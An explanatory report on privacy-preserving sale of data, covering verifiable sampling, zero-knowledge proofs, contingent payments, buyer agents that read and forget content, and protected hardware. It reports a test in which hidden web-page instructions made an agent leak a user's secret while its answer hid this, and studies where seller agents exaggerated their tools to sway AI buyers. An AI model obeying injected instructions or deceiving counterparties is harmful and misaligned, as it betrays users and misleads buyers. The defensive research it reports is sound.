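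A single buyer can choose which records to check, but if an owner wants one sample to convince every buyer, outsiders can't tell whether a friend of the owner chose it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) instead uses a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The owner registers its commitment with several independent servers, and a beacon number published a few seconds later determines which records the owner must open. The draw is fair if at least one of the required servers is honest and not enough of the beacon's operators collude to control it.

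An owner could still register the same log several times, with the records in a different order each time, and publish only the most favorable random sample. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad and each sample opens 100 records, a single sample misses all the bad ones 35% of the time, but at least one of five samples does so 88% of the time. In Karamuk and colleagues' scheme, the owner and buyer agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and the buyer asks the servers directly which commitment they hold, so the owner can't secretly discard an unfavorable sample.

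The method is fast. Committing to 100,000 items takes a fifth of a second, and checking the receipt takes less than a quarter of a second. But Karamuk and colleagues point out that a sample can't show that the owner left nothing out. Suppose that replacing a bearing cured a certain vibration in 60 cases out of 100. If the owner deletes the 40 failures before committing, every record a buyer opens will be genuine, but the log will wrongly suggest that the repair always works.

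### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a buyer that a statement about data is true without showing the data. *zkSBOM* (2026), a paper on sharing lists of software components, gives three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover always succeeds, a dishonest one fails except with negligible probability, and the person checking learns only that the statement is true.

Many of these proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. The owner commits to the data and rewrites the statement as an equation between polynomials that holds only if the statement is true. If the buyer tests a false equation of that degree at one point chosen at random from 2<sup>64</sup>, the chance that it passes is less than 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>. Random masking hides the data even at the point the buyer tests. The random point usually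 comes from a hash of the owner's earlier messages, so the owner can put the whole proof in one file that anyone can check later.

The log's owner could prove that all 20,000 records are different, that they cover the past five years, or that the pump ran properly after at least 16,000 of the repairs. With a related tool, the zero-knowledge set, the owner commits to a set and can then prove, for any item a buyer names, whether the set contains it, without revealing even the set's size. If the set lists every combination of pump model and fault in the log, a factory can ask about a rare, dangerous fault that a sample of 100 repairs would probably miss, but it has to describe the fault exactly as the owner recorded it.

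These statements describe only the file, so the proofs would be just as valid for a log of invented pump repairs. Someone who saw the repairs has to vouch for them. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025), a system for scoring data before a sale, assumes that the original source or a trusted authority has signed the data. The owner of signed records could prove that every record has a valid signature without showing the records.

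The amount of computation a proof needs depends heavily on the statement being proved. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is about proving that a data marketplace divided a buyer's payment correctly among sellers. In its example, a drug company pays $1 million for several hospitals' records, and the marketplace secretly moves 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large client. Nobody else can recompute the shares, because privacy rules keep the patient records hidden.

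The standard way to compute such shares compares every record for sale with every one of the buyer's test cases, and proving all those comparisons is slow. Wang and colleagues instead sort similar records into groups and count how many fall in each, which is much easier to prove. Proofs for ten tables of 5,000 to 10,000 rows took between 6 seconds and a little over 2 minutes. A proof for a collection of 60,000 images took 24 minutes, and a proof for a different collection of 50,000 images took 38 minutes. Checking a proof took less than 5 seconds. When Wang and colleagues ran the same calculation for the smallest table through a general-purpose proof system, it used more than 87 gigabytes of memory and had not finished after an hour.

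In this system, the proof stops the marketplace from cheating on payments, but the marketplace still sees all the data and could copy the records. In another system, ZK-DV, each seller proves the value of its own data, but the buyer must show its test cases to the sellers. ZK-DV's largest reported run covered 256 images and took about 50 minutes per seller.

### Exchanging the key for the money

Proofs help the buyer decide, but one side still has to go first when the file and the money change hands. In 2011, Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way around this called zero-knowledge contingent payment. It uses a blockchain, a public ledger that can hold money until someone meets a condition. As *VeriML* (2019) describes it, the exchange works as follows:

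1. The seller encrypts the file with a secret key. It sends the buyer the encrypted file, a hash of the key, and a zero-knowledge proof that the key with this hash unlocks the promised file.
2. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment on the blockchain. The money will go to whoever publishes a key that matches the hash.
3. The seller publishes the key to collect the money, and the buyer uses it to open the file.

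If the seller never publishes the key, the buyer gets the money back after a deadline. Anyone can see the key once it is published, so both sides have to keep the encrypted file private.

An early contingent payment protocol used a proof system that needed starting parameters from someone both sides trusted. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) notes that the protocol let the buyer generate them to avoid bringing in a third party. This meant a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that leaked part of the file. Some newer proof systems take their parameters from a public ceremony with many participants.

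Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol in which the encrypted file has to match a commitment that the buyer already holds, so a factory that has opened 60 random records can be sure of receiving the same log it sampled. If each repair takes up a kilobyte, the log is about 20 megabytes. According to *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025), preparing the proof for a 32-megabyte file took about 6,300 seconds with the original protocol and takes 4.8 seconds with a new version. Checking the proof takes about one second whatever the size of the file. Another version adds less than 50% to the download, while the original made it at least ten times larger.

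The speed comes from checking only a random sample, as with the 60 openings. A sample could miss a few corrupted pieces, so the seller first extends the file with an error-correcting code, which lets the buyer repair limited damage. If the code doubles the file's length, a seller has to corrupt more than a quarter of the pieces to make it unreadable, and 128 random checks would all miss that much damage about once in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts. The same paper moves the payment to Lightning, a network that settles Bitcoin payments outside the main ledger, which reduces the fee from about 10 dollars to less than a cent.

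Other protocols avoid most of the proof work by handling disputes afterwards. *FairSwap* (2018) uses no zero-knowledge proofs. *PriME-Deal* (2026) builds on *FairSwap*. The seller reveals the key first, and the sale becomes final unless the buyer challenges the key within a short period.

These protocols ensure that the buyer receives the agreed file, but the file may still be useless to the buyer. In *Towards Probabilistic Semantic Assurance in Decentralized Data Exchange*, Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues therefore let the buyer read a random sample after the money is in escrow but before the sale becomes final. The seller encrypts each piece of the file under a separate key and first reveals only the keys for the sample. If the buyer approves, the seller publishes the remaining keys and collects the payment.

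The buyer can also decline to buy, return under another name and sample again. A factory that reads 60 of the 20,000 repairs each time would see half the log after about 230 abandoned deals. Karapapas and colleagues suggest charging a fee for each sample or requiring a deposit.

### Scoring data the buyer cannot see

A proof covers facts that the seller knows, but whether the log adds anything to what a factory already has depends on the factory's own records. Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate a result from both sets of data without showing their data to each other.

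Suppose the seller holds the number 30, the buyer holds 12, and they want the sum. The seller gives the buyer a random number, say 5,081, and keeps the difference, −5,051. The buyer likewise gives the seller a random number, 700, and keeps −688. Each side adds the number it kept to the number it received, which gives −4,351 for the seller and 4,393 for the buyer, and these two totals add up to 42. Neither side learns anything from the random number it receives, but a buyer who knows the sum can subtract 12 to find the seller's 30. Multiplication works similarly but takes many more messages, which makes large computations slow.

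Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, use this method to let a buyer's model score a seller's data. The buyer would like to know how much the model's error on some test cases would fall if it trained on the new data. Training a model under encryption is expensive, so they estimate the improvement with

$$\hat U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}g_i$$

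Here $g_i$ measures how the error on the seller's record $i$ changes as the model's settings change, $g_{\text{test}}$ measures the same for the buyer's test cases, and $H$ describes how sharply the error curves around the current settings. A record scores well if adjusting the model to fit it would also reduce the error on the test cases. The buyer can calculate $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}$ on its own without encryption, so only the seller's part and one final multiplication need protection.

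Xu and colleagues ranked data sets by score and compared this with their ranking by actual improvement from retraining. Across 100 sets of breast cancer records, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.84 when up to half the diagnoses in a set were wrong, and 0.81 when a third of the measurements were missing. In a test on photographs of planes and cars, the buyer's training data had ten planes for every car. The correlation was 0.92 across all the sets on offer, but only 0.25 among those that were mostly cars.

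The score ranks datasets but does not price them, so it helps a factory more in choosing between ten logs than in valuing one. It is also designed for simple models and assumes that both sides follow the rules.

Wong and colleagues designed PrivaDE for parties who may cheat. The seller picks a small representative set of records, and the buyer randomly checks that the other records resemble it. The two sides then jointly compute a score from how often the buyer's model is wrong on the chosen records, how unsure it is, and how varied the records are. Scoring 1,000 images took 13 to 56 minutes in total, including 45 seconds to 15 minutes of work that could only be done once the data was ready. An earlier method took about 16 hours for 2,000 images.

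Those times come from two programs running on a single computer. The programs exchanged more than 400 gigabytes of messages in the smallest test, which would take about an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and about 1.6 terabytes in the largest. PrivaDE also treats a high error rate as a sign that the model has something to learn from the data, but it may equally mean that the seller's labels are wrong. Invented repairs could therefore score well, so the signature from a trusted authority is essential.

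The score itself reveals some information about the data. Xu and colleagues warn that a determined buyer could in theory reconstruct data from many scores. They suggest revealing just whether the score passes a threshold, so each query returns only a yes or no. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, find that adding noise does not easily fix this leak. Differential privacy, the standard approach, adds enough noise that no single record can noticeably change the result, but valuing records means measuring how much each one changes it. The noise distorts the values of rare records most, and in the pump log those may be the 20 repairs of a dangerous fault that a factory most wants.

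A buyer who likes the score still needs to know that it came from the file they are paying for. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) points out that contingent payment alone doesn't guarantee this. The paper's solution is for the joint computation to produce the score, the encrypted data and the hash of the key together, from the same input.

### The forklift and the elephant

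Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *NDAI* that selling things by proving facts about them requires buyers to know what to ask. For example, a buyer might receive proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline, pay for it expecting a forklift, and receive an elephant. The proof was correct, but the buyer had not thought to ask how much water the machine drinks. Each further question needs another proof, which takes time and computing.

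In the same way, a factory whose pumps move hot slurry might receive proof that the log is recent, has no duplicates and records 16,000 successful repairs, and find after paying that every pump in it moved clean, cold water.

The second objection is that a proven fact can be valuable in itself. A proof that hides a method perfectly still reveals that the method exists. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Just confirming that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. They conclude that a buyer's program should examine the whole item inside protected hardware, which a later section describes.

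Neither objection matters much when selling a log. Reading randomly chosen records can show buyers things they didn't think to ask about. A mechanic who reads 60 records, for example, will notice that none of them mentions slurry, and the owner reveals only 0.3% of the log. Proving that a log identifies 80% of faults also doesn't help a competitor identify any of them, although answers about which faults the log covers could reveal which problems the owner's customers have had.

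Both objections apply fully to the twelve rules. The page is too short for random openings. The buyer learns too little from a vague claim, such as that the rules improve repairs, and a precise claim comes close to disclosing the rules.

The owner could instead prove a test result. The factory would supply 200 past faults, and the owner would prove that an agent using the committed rules identified 160 of them. But this requires proving every step of a language model's computation. Such models have billions of parameters, whereas the largest model in PrivaDE's tests had 4.5 million. Wong and colleagues cut that to 1.7 million before running it.

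A plain commitment is still useful to the owner of the rules if a confidentiality agreement ends in a lawsuit. If the owner registers a commitment to the page before first meeting the factory, they can open it in court to prove that the rules existed by that date. This does not prove that the factory's mechanics learned the rules from the page.

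## Buyers' agents that read the content and forget it

The twelve rules are too few to sample and too short to prove much about, so their owner needs a reader who can forget them. Arrow's possession premise holds for people because they cannot choose to forget what they have read. Reading a document doesn't change a language model. The document is only in the model's context, the text it is given for one task, and the model retains nothing once someone deletes that text. A factory could have a copy of its agent read the rules and report only whether to buy them, then delete the copy.

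People have suggested doing the same with human memory. In the LessWrong post *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic*, johnswentworth (2024) recalled a conversation a couple of years earlier about drugs that would let people act normally for a while and remember nothing afterwards. A comment under the post applies this to negotiations. One person takes the drug, the other reveals a secret that affects the deal, and the first records a message telling their future self whether to accept. johnswentworth guessed that this had little immediate practical value, but another commenter, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, replied that "it solves IP rights entirely". Others pointed out that sedatives strong enough to block memory also impair thinking, so the buyer would be in a poor state to judge the secret.

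*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies such forgetting with game theory, where models usually assume that players remember everything. It imagines a pill that erases chosen memories, and a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer pays a third party, holds the spy in custody and checks the list. If the list is no good, the buyer takes the pill and gets the money back. The refund is safe for the spy because the buyer no longer remembers the names. The buyer can also make the spy take the pill after a sale, so that the spy can't sell the list again.

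### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman and colleagues had already built a simulated market on this principle, called the Information Bazaar. Language models act for the buyers and the sellers, and a purchase goes as follows:

1. A buyer gives its agent a question and a budget.
2. The agent posts the question on a bulletin board, with the most it may spend.
3. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with a limited number of offers. Each offer contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how closely it matches the question.
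4. The buyer's agent removes duplicates and narrows the offers down to three. A language model reads those three with their prices and decides which to buy.
5. The market pays the sellers of the chosen passages and erases the rest from the agent's memory.
6. The agent may use what it has bought to ask follow-up questions. In the end it writes an answer for the buyer from the purchased passages alone.

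The goods were passages from 725 research papers on language models. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, wrote questions that particular passages answered, and Rahaman and colleagues kept the best 110. The passage behind each question is its "gold passage". In one experiment, agents chose among the gold passage and two others, at various prices. They either read the passages or saw only the titles of the paper and section. The table gives the change that reading made, in percentage points:

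| What the agent bought | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +18.34 | +17.24 | +4.79 |
| The gold passage and others | −13.06 | +1.38 | +3.83 |
| Only other passages | −6.65 | −14.75 | −3.45 |
| Nothing | +3.63 | −6.90 | −6.71 |

GPT-4 also preferred the answers Llama 2 agents wrote when they could read passages before buying them, especially when the agents spent more. Without this inspection, the answers stopped improving beyond a spend of 50 credits (a passage cost about 10). Two people who repeated 50 of the comparisons agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

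These results are for models of that time, and today's models are much stronger. The setting was also easy, because every question had a good answer for sale and the passages came from real papers. The agents had to judge whether a passage fit the question but never had to spot a fake. All three models bought the wrong passages less often once they could read them, and rejecting bad passages is much of the point of reading them. But the paper's formal argument for inspection assumes that reading a passage can never make it less attractive.

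The experiments didn't test forgetting. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the market's operator controls the buyers' agents and deletes whatever they don't buy.

### What the agent has to forget

To forget the seller's content, an agent has to delete the text, everything it derived from the text, and as much of its decision as would reveal the content. The text is the easiest of these to delete. While reading the twelve rules, the agent may also have written a summary or changed next week's maintenance plan.

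To test how hard forgetting is, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave agents a piece of information, such as a home address, let them carry on working, and then tried several ways of making them forget it. In a separate test, the information was a user's preference that ruled out one of two nearly identical providers. The user withdrew the preference before the agent chose a provider.

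| Method | Revealed the information in ordinary tasks | Still avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Remove the original text but keep the agent's notes | 39–94% | 80% |
| Start again without the information | 0% | 32% |
| Rewind and redo the later work | 0% | 32% |

An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, so an agent that has successfully forgotten it should avoid the provider at about the same rate. Deleting the memory record had no effect, because the information survived in the agent's summaries and plans. Agents told to forget the information always revealed it in answer to at least one of six probing questions, one of which asked what they had been told to forget. No agent mentioned the preference in the provider test, so every method would have passed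 a search of the agents' output for the forbidden words.

Software that runs language models also stores intermediate results, to avoid processing the same text twice. When Yao and colleagues removed only the stored results for the information itself, agents still revealed it in up to 93% of cases, because the results for later text had been computed with the information present. Two methods worked: rewinding to a point before the information arrived, and starting again. Rewinding takes less computing if the information arrived late. The tests used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a larger model's stored results would carry information forward in the same way.

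This is a reason for a buyer to use a separate inspector. The factory starts a fresh copy of its agent, gives it whatever it needs to judge the rules, and deletes it after the verdict. Deleting the copy amounts to starting again, but little is lost because the copy has no other work. The factory's main agent never sees the page.

Copies may remain elsewhere. The company that runs the model may keep a record of everything it processes, and if it later trains a model on those records, the rules could end up in the model's parameters, which Yao and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. A commenter on johnswentworth's post noted that, similarly, people who can't form new memories still get better at a skill they practise. The factory could also save the page before its agent reads it. Schlegel and Sun name such hidden copies as the main obstacle, since the seller can't rely on a promise to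 forget that it can't check. The seller therefore needs the inspection to run on a machine that the buyer doesn't control, or on the protected hardware that the next section describes.

### What a verdict gives away

Even if an agent deletes everything it read, its decision can reveal some of it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors. People may not want to share their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it knows about everyone it finds unsuitable. But anyone who learns that the system rejected a person learns something about that person's health.

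A buyer can exploit this. Suppose the owner of the twelve rules has said which faults they cover, and each rule names which of 16 parts a mechanic should check first. The factory numbers the parts and tells its agent to approve the page only if the part in rule 1 is between 1 and 8. The verdict halves the possibilities, and three more rounds of halving identify the part. The factory can therefore learn one rule from four verdicts and all twelve from 48.

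A factory that couldn't guess what the rules contain could still extract the page one character at a time. If each character is one of 32, identifying it takes five yes-or-no verdicts, so a page of 900 characters takes 4,500, which a program could collect quickly. More detailed verdicts leak faster. An agent that names the most it would pay, in whole dollars from 0 to 65,535, can convey as much as 16 yes-or-no answers, so three such offers are enough for all twelve rules. The log is much safer. If each of its 20,000 repairs is one of about a thousand combinations of pump, symptom and remedy, copying them all would take 200,000 yes-or-no verdicts.

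The page's owner could charge for each inspection. If the page sells for 5,000 dollars, 48 verdicts at 105 dollars each would cost 5,040 dollars, more than the page itself. An honest factory pays the fee once, and the owner can deduct it from the price. The fee must also be high enough to protect the most valuable rule. If one rule accounts for half the page's value and a buyer can learn it from four verdicts, the buyer would get 2,500 dollars' worth of advice for 420 dollars. Only a fee above 625 dollars would prevent that.

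The owner could instead limit each factory to three verdicts, which is too few to work out even one rule. But 16 factories could reconstruct the page by pooling their verdicts, and one factory could do the same by using 16 names.

Making every yes binding works better, as in the Bazaar, where an agent that accepts an offer has bought the content. The factory then gets only the noes for free. To find the part in rule 1 without paying, it has to rule out the other 15 parts without getting a yes, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. Otherwise it buys the page, which is all the owner wanted.

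A dishonest factory could get around this if its agent compares several offers at once. It could list 16 worthless files of its own at one cent each and have the agent buy the one whose number matches the part in rule 1. To prevent this, the market's operator could write the inspector's instructions or let each copy of the agent see only one seller's goods.

An honest verdict also leaks information if the agent gives its reasons. If the agent rejects a rule because the factory already follows it, the factory learns that 20,000 repairs support what its mechanics do. If the agent calls the rule useful but too expensive, the factory learns that its mechanics are probably checking the wrong part first, and they can try starting with other parts.

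The seller also learns from the buyer's decisions, and Schlegel and Sun show that the seller may be better off forgetting them. Suppose the owner of the log sells two monthly updates, and a factory values each at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 dollars. An owner who remembers the first sale will charge factories that bought more for the second update. Factories foresee this, and some skip the first update to get a lower price on the second. The owner then does best to charge 300 dollars at first, followed by 600 to factories that bought and 300 to the others, which earns 450 on average. An owner who can't remember who bought charges 500 each time and earns 500 on average.

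### How well agents choose

An agent that forgets perfectly is useful only if it judges well before it forgets. Rahaman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often bought both of two rewordings of the same passage. It did much better when they told it to write out an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who guarded the money. Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of poor quality. All three models tested favoured or avoided passages depending on the order in which they saw them.

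In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how far sellers' wording sways AI shoppers. They gave models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one product in each pair. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price to GPT-4o, 14.0% to Llama 3.3 and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. If a similar sentence were worth 19.8% to an agent buying a 5,000-dollar log, the agent would pay nearly 1,000 dollars more for it.

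Some of this may be reasonable, since a true recommendation is evidence of quality, and the same sentence had almost no effect for a coffee machine. But GPT-4o also accepted a 22.3% higher price for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that 1 in 10 buyers return, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Some models also made mistakes on price alone. With no added sentence, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive of two identical products 35% of the time when the prices differed by 10%.

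Sales language can also lead an agent to choose a poor fit. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, choose between software tools by their descriptions. Combining several kinds of uncheckable praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification helped no more than a single superlative. Praise never led either model to choose a tool for the wrong region or language, but it raised how often nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task from 16% to 51%. An agent buying data might similarly notice that a log covers the wrong kind of pump but overlook that it has only five repairs of the right kind. When the two descriptions were identical, the models picked the one listed first about 72 percentage points more often.

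Sellers' agents learn to exploit such weaknesses without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents instructed only to compete exaggerated what their tools could do, whichever model ran them. With one model, they exaggerated so much that buyers chose by position in the list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI seller rewrote product descriptions once, using data on competitors' sales. Market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and by 2.5 to 6 points on average. The same study found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of a page before an update and the top row after it, so a seller or buyer who adjusts for one version's bias may be wrong about the next. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a study of a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace found that agents tended to accept the first proposal,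 making speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to sellers as quality.

In most of these experiments, the agents chose from descriptions and never examined the product. An inspector that reads the log itself has better evidence, and the Bazaar results suggest that this helps. But the seller writes both the log and its description, and can put praise such as "proven in thousands of repairs" in the log's introduction or rules.

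The market's operator can reduce the problem by listing each tool's limits in separate fields and leaving out the sales text, which raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% in Wang's study. A warning in the model's instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. The operator can also shuffle the offers, and a buyer can run several copies of its agent with the offers in different orders and take the majority choice.

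Agents may also pay for what they already know. *Paying to Know* (2026) argues that an agent should buy data only when its own knowledge can't settle the question, and should stop when the next item is worth less than its price. The factory's inspector needs the factory's own repair rules when it reads the page, or it can't tell which of the twelve are new. Testing a memory on the buyer's own tasks, which a later section covers, is a more direct way to find out.

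### Judging information takes more information

Even a careful reader may not know enough to judge what it reads. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a claim raises a buyer's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. Suppose the event is a bearing failure within a year, which would cost the factory 500 dollars, and replacing the bearing now costs 150. At 10% the expected loss is 50 dollars, so the factory leaves the bearing alone. The seller's records show that many such bearings failed, which raises the estimate to 40% and the expected loss to 200 dollars. The inspector concludes that the factory should replace the bearing and that the records are worth 50 dollars.

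The missing context is that most of those pumps had run without enough oil. Given that, the expected loss is 100 dollars, the factory should leave the bearing alone after all, and the records are worth nothing. A seller who knows about the oil earns more by leaving it out. The inspector then reads everything the seller offered and still makes the wrong decision, spending 150 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 100.

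Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the inspector ask the market for information that would help it judge the records before it decides about them. For example, the former operator might offer the pumps' oil records for 5 dollars. Another inspector considers that offer and may also ask the market about it, and this can repeat up to a fixed number of levels.

A buyer can choose badly if it uses each purchase only for the question that prompted it. For example, a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that rice is unhealthy. When the buyer's agent asks about these offers, a third seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this last fact only to judge the other offers and then forgets it, it eats rice when boiled legumes would have been better.

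In the recursive inspection protocol, agents keep whatever they buy and forget only what they decline. The decisions run from the deepest question back to the original one. The inspector at the deepest level has read every offer and chooses among the last ones. The market then deletes the offers the inspector declined, and the next decision uses the remaining offers and everything bought so far. The factory makes the final choice using only the purchased information.

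They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which agents pay for what they carry forward. Without that payment rule, an inspector that has read everything would often prefer to buy nothing and just tell the factory what to do. That would be best for the factory, but the content would again leak through the verdict and the sellers would go unpaid.

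The proof assumes a buyer who weighs evidence perfectly. It also compares protocols on the same set of offers, although sellers would probably offer different things under different rules. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have published working software for such a market but no experiments with language models, so nobody knows whether real agents, with the biases described above, would judge better after several rounds or only read more sales text.

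Each round also costs money, which can keep good information off the market. In an example from a related scheme that rewards AI models for useful information, someone can cheaply cast doubt on a sound claim, but the evidence that answers the doubt costs 100. A model that foresees the objection never makes the claim. The owner of a good repair rule could likewise decide not to offer it if a rival can post a plausible objection for a dollar and the test that would answer it costs more than the rule would earn.

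## Negotiation inside protected hardware

The owner of the twelve rules doesn't want them inspected on a machine that the factory controls. The factory doesn't want its inspector to run on the owner's machines either, because the inspector needs to know the factory's own repair rules and the most the factory would pay. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware designed to run a program without letting even the machine's owner see or alter its data, could suit both sides.

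### How the hardware works

On ordinary cloud computers, the provider can read the memory of any program a customer runs. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected program's memory. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the processor decrypts each piece of data with a key specific to that program, works on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The operating system never has the key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it.

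The owner of the rules also has to know, from a distance, that the machine is a genuine TEE running the right program. This is the purpose of attestation, which works as follows:

1. The owner and the factory agree on a program, and each computes its hash.
2. When the program starts, the hardware computes the hash too. It puts the result in a report with details of the processor and its firmware, and signs the report with a key that never leaves the hardware.
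3. The owner checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker and compares the two hashes.
4. The report includes a key for an encrypted connection to the program, and the owner sends the rules through that connection.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect part of a single program. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This lets existing software run unchanged, but it leaves the owner with more code to check. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is moving to the newer kind. Language models usually run on graphics processors, some of which now have a protected mode. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this mode slowed the models by no more than 7%.

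Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the agreed program emailed the rules to the factory, the hardware would still run it and sign a valid report, so the owner has to read the code or pay an auditor to read it. ANSSI warns that cloud companies often add their own code to protected machines, and the report may not cover all of that code.

An agent with internet access is a particular risk. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. Instructions hidden in the café's web page led the agent to send the secret to an outside address, and its answer mentioned only the opening hours. The paper's system, CORDE, records every outgoing message's contents, recipient and reason before it leaves, in a log the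 user can inspect. This added 0.44% to the running time on a test of everyday agent tasks. The log would help an owner prove that the rules had leaked but would not undo the leak, and an inspector reading twelve rules does not need internet access.

The program can also limit each factory to one verdict, which matters because a dishonest factory could extract all twelve rules from 48 verdicts. But the hardware does not protect files on disk, so the machine's operator could restore an old copy of the program's count of verdicts after each inspection. The program has to keep the count somewhere that detects the old copy, such as the separate protected service in which CORDE keeps its log.

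### A sale between two agents

Stephenson and colleagues model a sale of this kind. The seller has information worth ω to the buyer. Only the seller knows ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a deal, the seller can still earn αω by using the information independently.

Without protection, Arrow's paradox applies. The buyer would use whatever the seller revealed without paying for it, so the seller reveals nothing and earns αω, and the buyer earns nothing.

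With a TEE, the sale has five steps:

1. The seller learns how much the information is worth.
2. Both sides decide whether to let agents inside the TEE negotiate for them. If either refuses, the seller reveals nothing, as before.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its own agent as much of the information as the hardware can safely protect.
4. The seller's agent shows the information to the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent makes an offer within its budget or leaves, and the seller's agent accepts the offer or leaves.
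5. If both accept, the TEE releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either leaves, it deletes everything.

Unlike with a confidentiality agreement, the seller has nothing to prove in court, because the buyer doesn't get the information unless it pays.

The agents choose the price P that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, a standard model of bargaining due to John Nash:

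$$\max_P\,(P-\alpha\omega)(\omega-P)$$

This splits the gain from the deal equally, and the price is

$$P = \theta\omega, \qquad \theta = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

If α is 0.5 and ω is 0.8, then θ is 0.75 and the price is 0.6. If one unit is 10,000 dollars, the factory pays 6,000 dollars for rules worth 8,000 to it. The rules' owner, who could have earned 4,000 without the sale, gains 2,000, and so does the factory.

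The main theorem is that if the hardware is secure and the agents make no mistakes, the seller shows everything and both sides prefer the TEE to no deal. Holding back would cost the seller money. For example, an owner who showed only half of the 8,000 dollars' worth of rules would get 3,000 dollars for that half and could earn 2,000 from the rest. The total of 5,000 is 1,000 less than the owner would get by selling everything. The seller also doesn't have to give away some know-how to prove they have more, as the inventors in Anton and Yao's work did.

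The formula assumes that the seller gives up what it could have earned with the information, as in an exclusive sale. If the owner of the rules could still earn the 4,000 dollars after the sale, for instance from factories that don't compete with this one, the sale would cost the owner nothing and an equal split would put the price at 4,000 dollars. The owner would then have 8,000 dollars in total, and the factory would gain 4,000.

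A buyer might try to lower the price by giving its agent a small budget. With a budget of 4,500 dollars, the agent can't pay 6,000, and the seller would still rather take 4,500 than keep the rules and earn 4,000. But any seller whose rules are worth more than 9,000 would walk away. Stephenson and colleagues add that the seller could respond by offering only part of the information or by insisting on seeing the budget first.

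### How much the hardware can protect

No trusted execution environment is perfectly secure. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting the secret among machines that different companies run, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. They then ask how valuable the secret must be for collusion to be profitable.

Suppose each company that breaks into its own machine has a chance p of being caught, independently of the others. The chance that nobody catches any of the k companies is (1 − p)^k, and in that case each takes an equal share of the secret's value, ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty C. Colluding doesn't pay if

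$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)C$$

which means that the most valuable secret the hardware can protect is worth

$$\frac{k\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

An earlier line of the published derivation has $p^k$ as the chance of detection. That would make larger conspiracies harder to catch, and it doesn't lead to this formula. The limit depends heavily on how likely detection is:

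| Companies that must collude (k) | Limit if p is 50% | Limit if p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × C | 0.005 × C |
| 2 | 6 × C | 0.020 × C |
| 3 | 21 × C | 0.045 × C |

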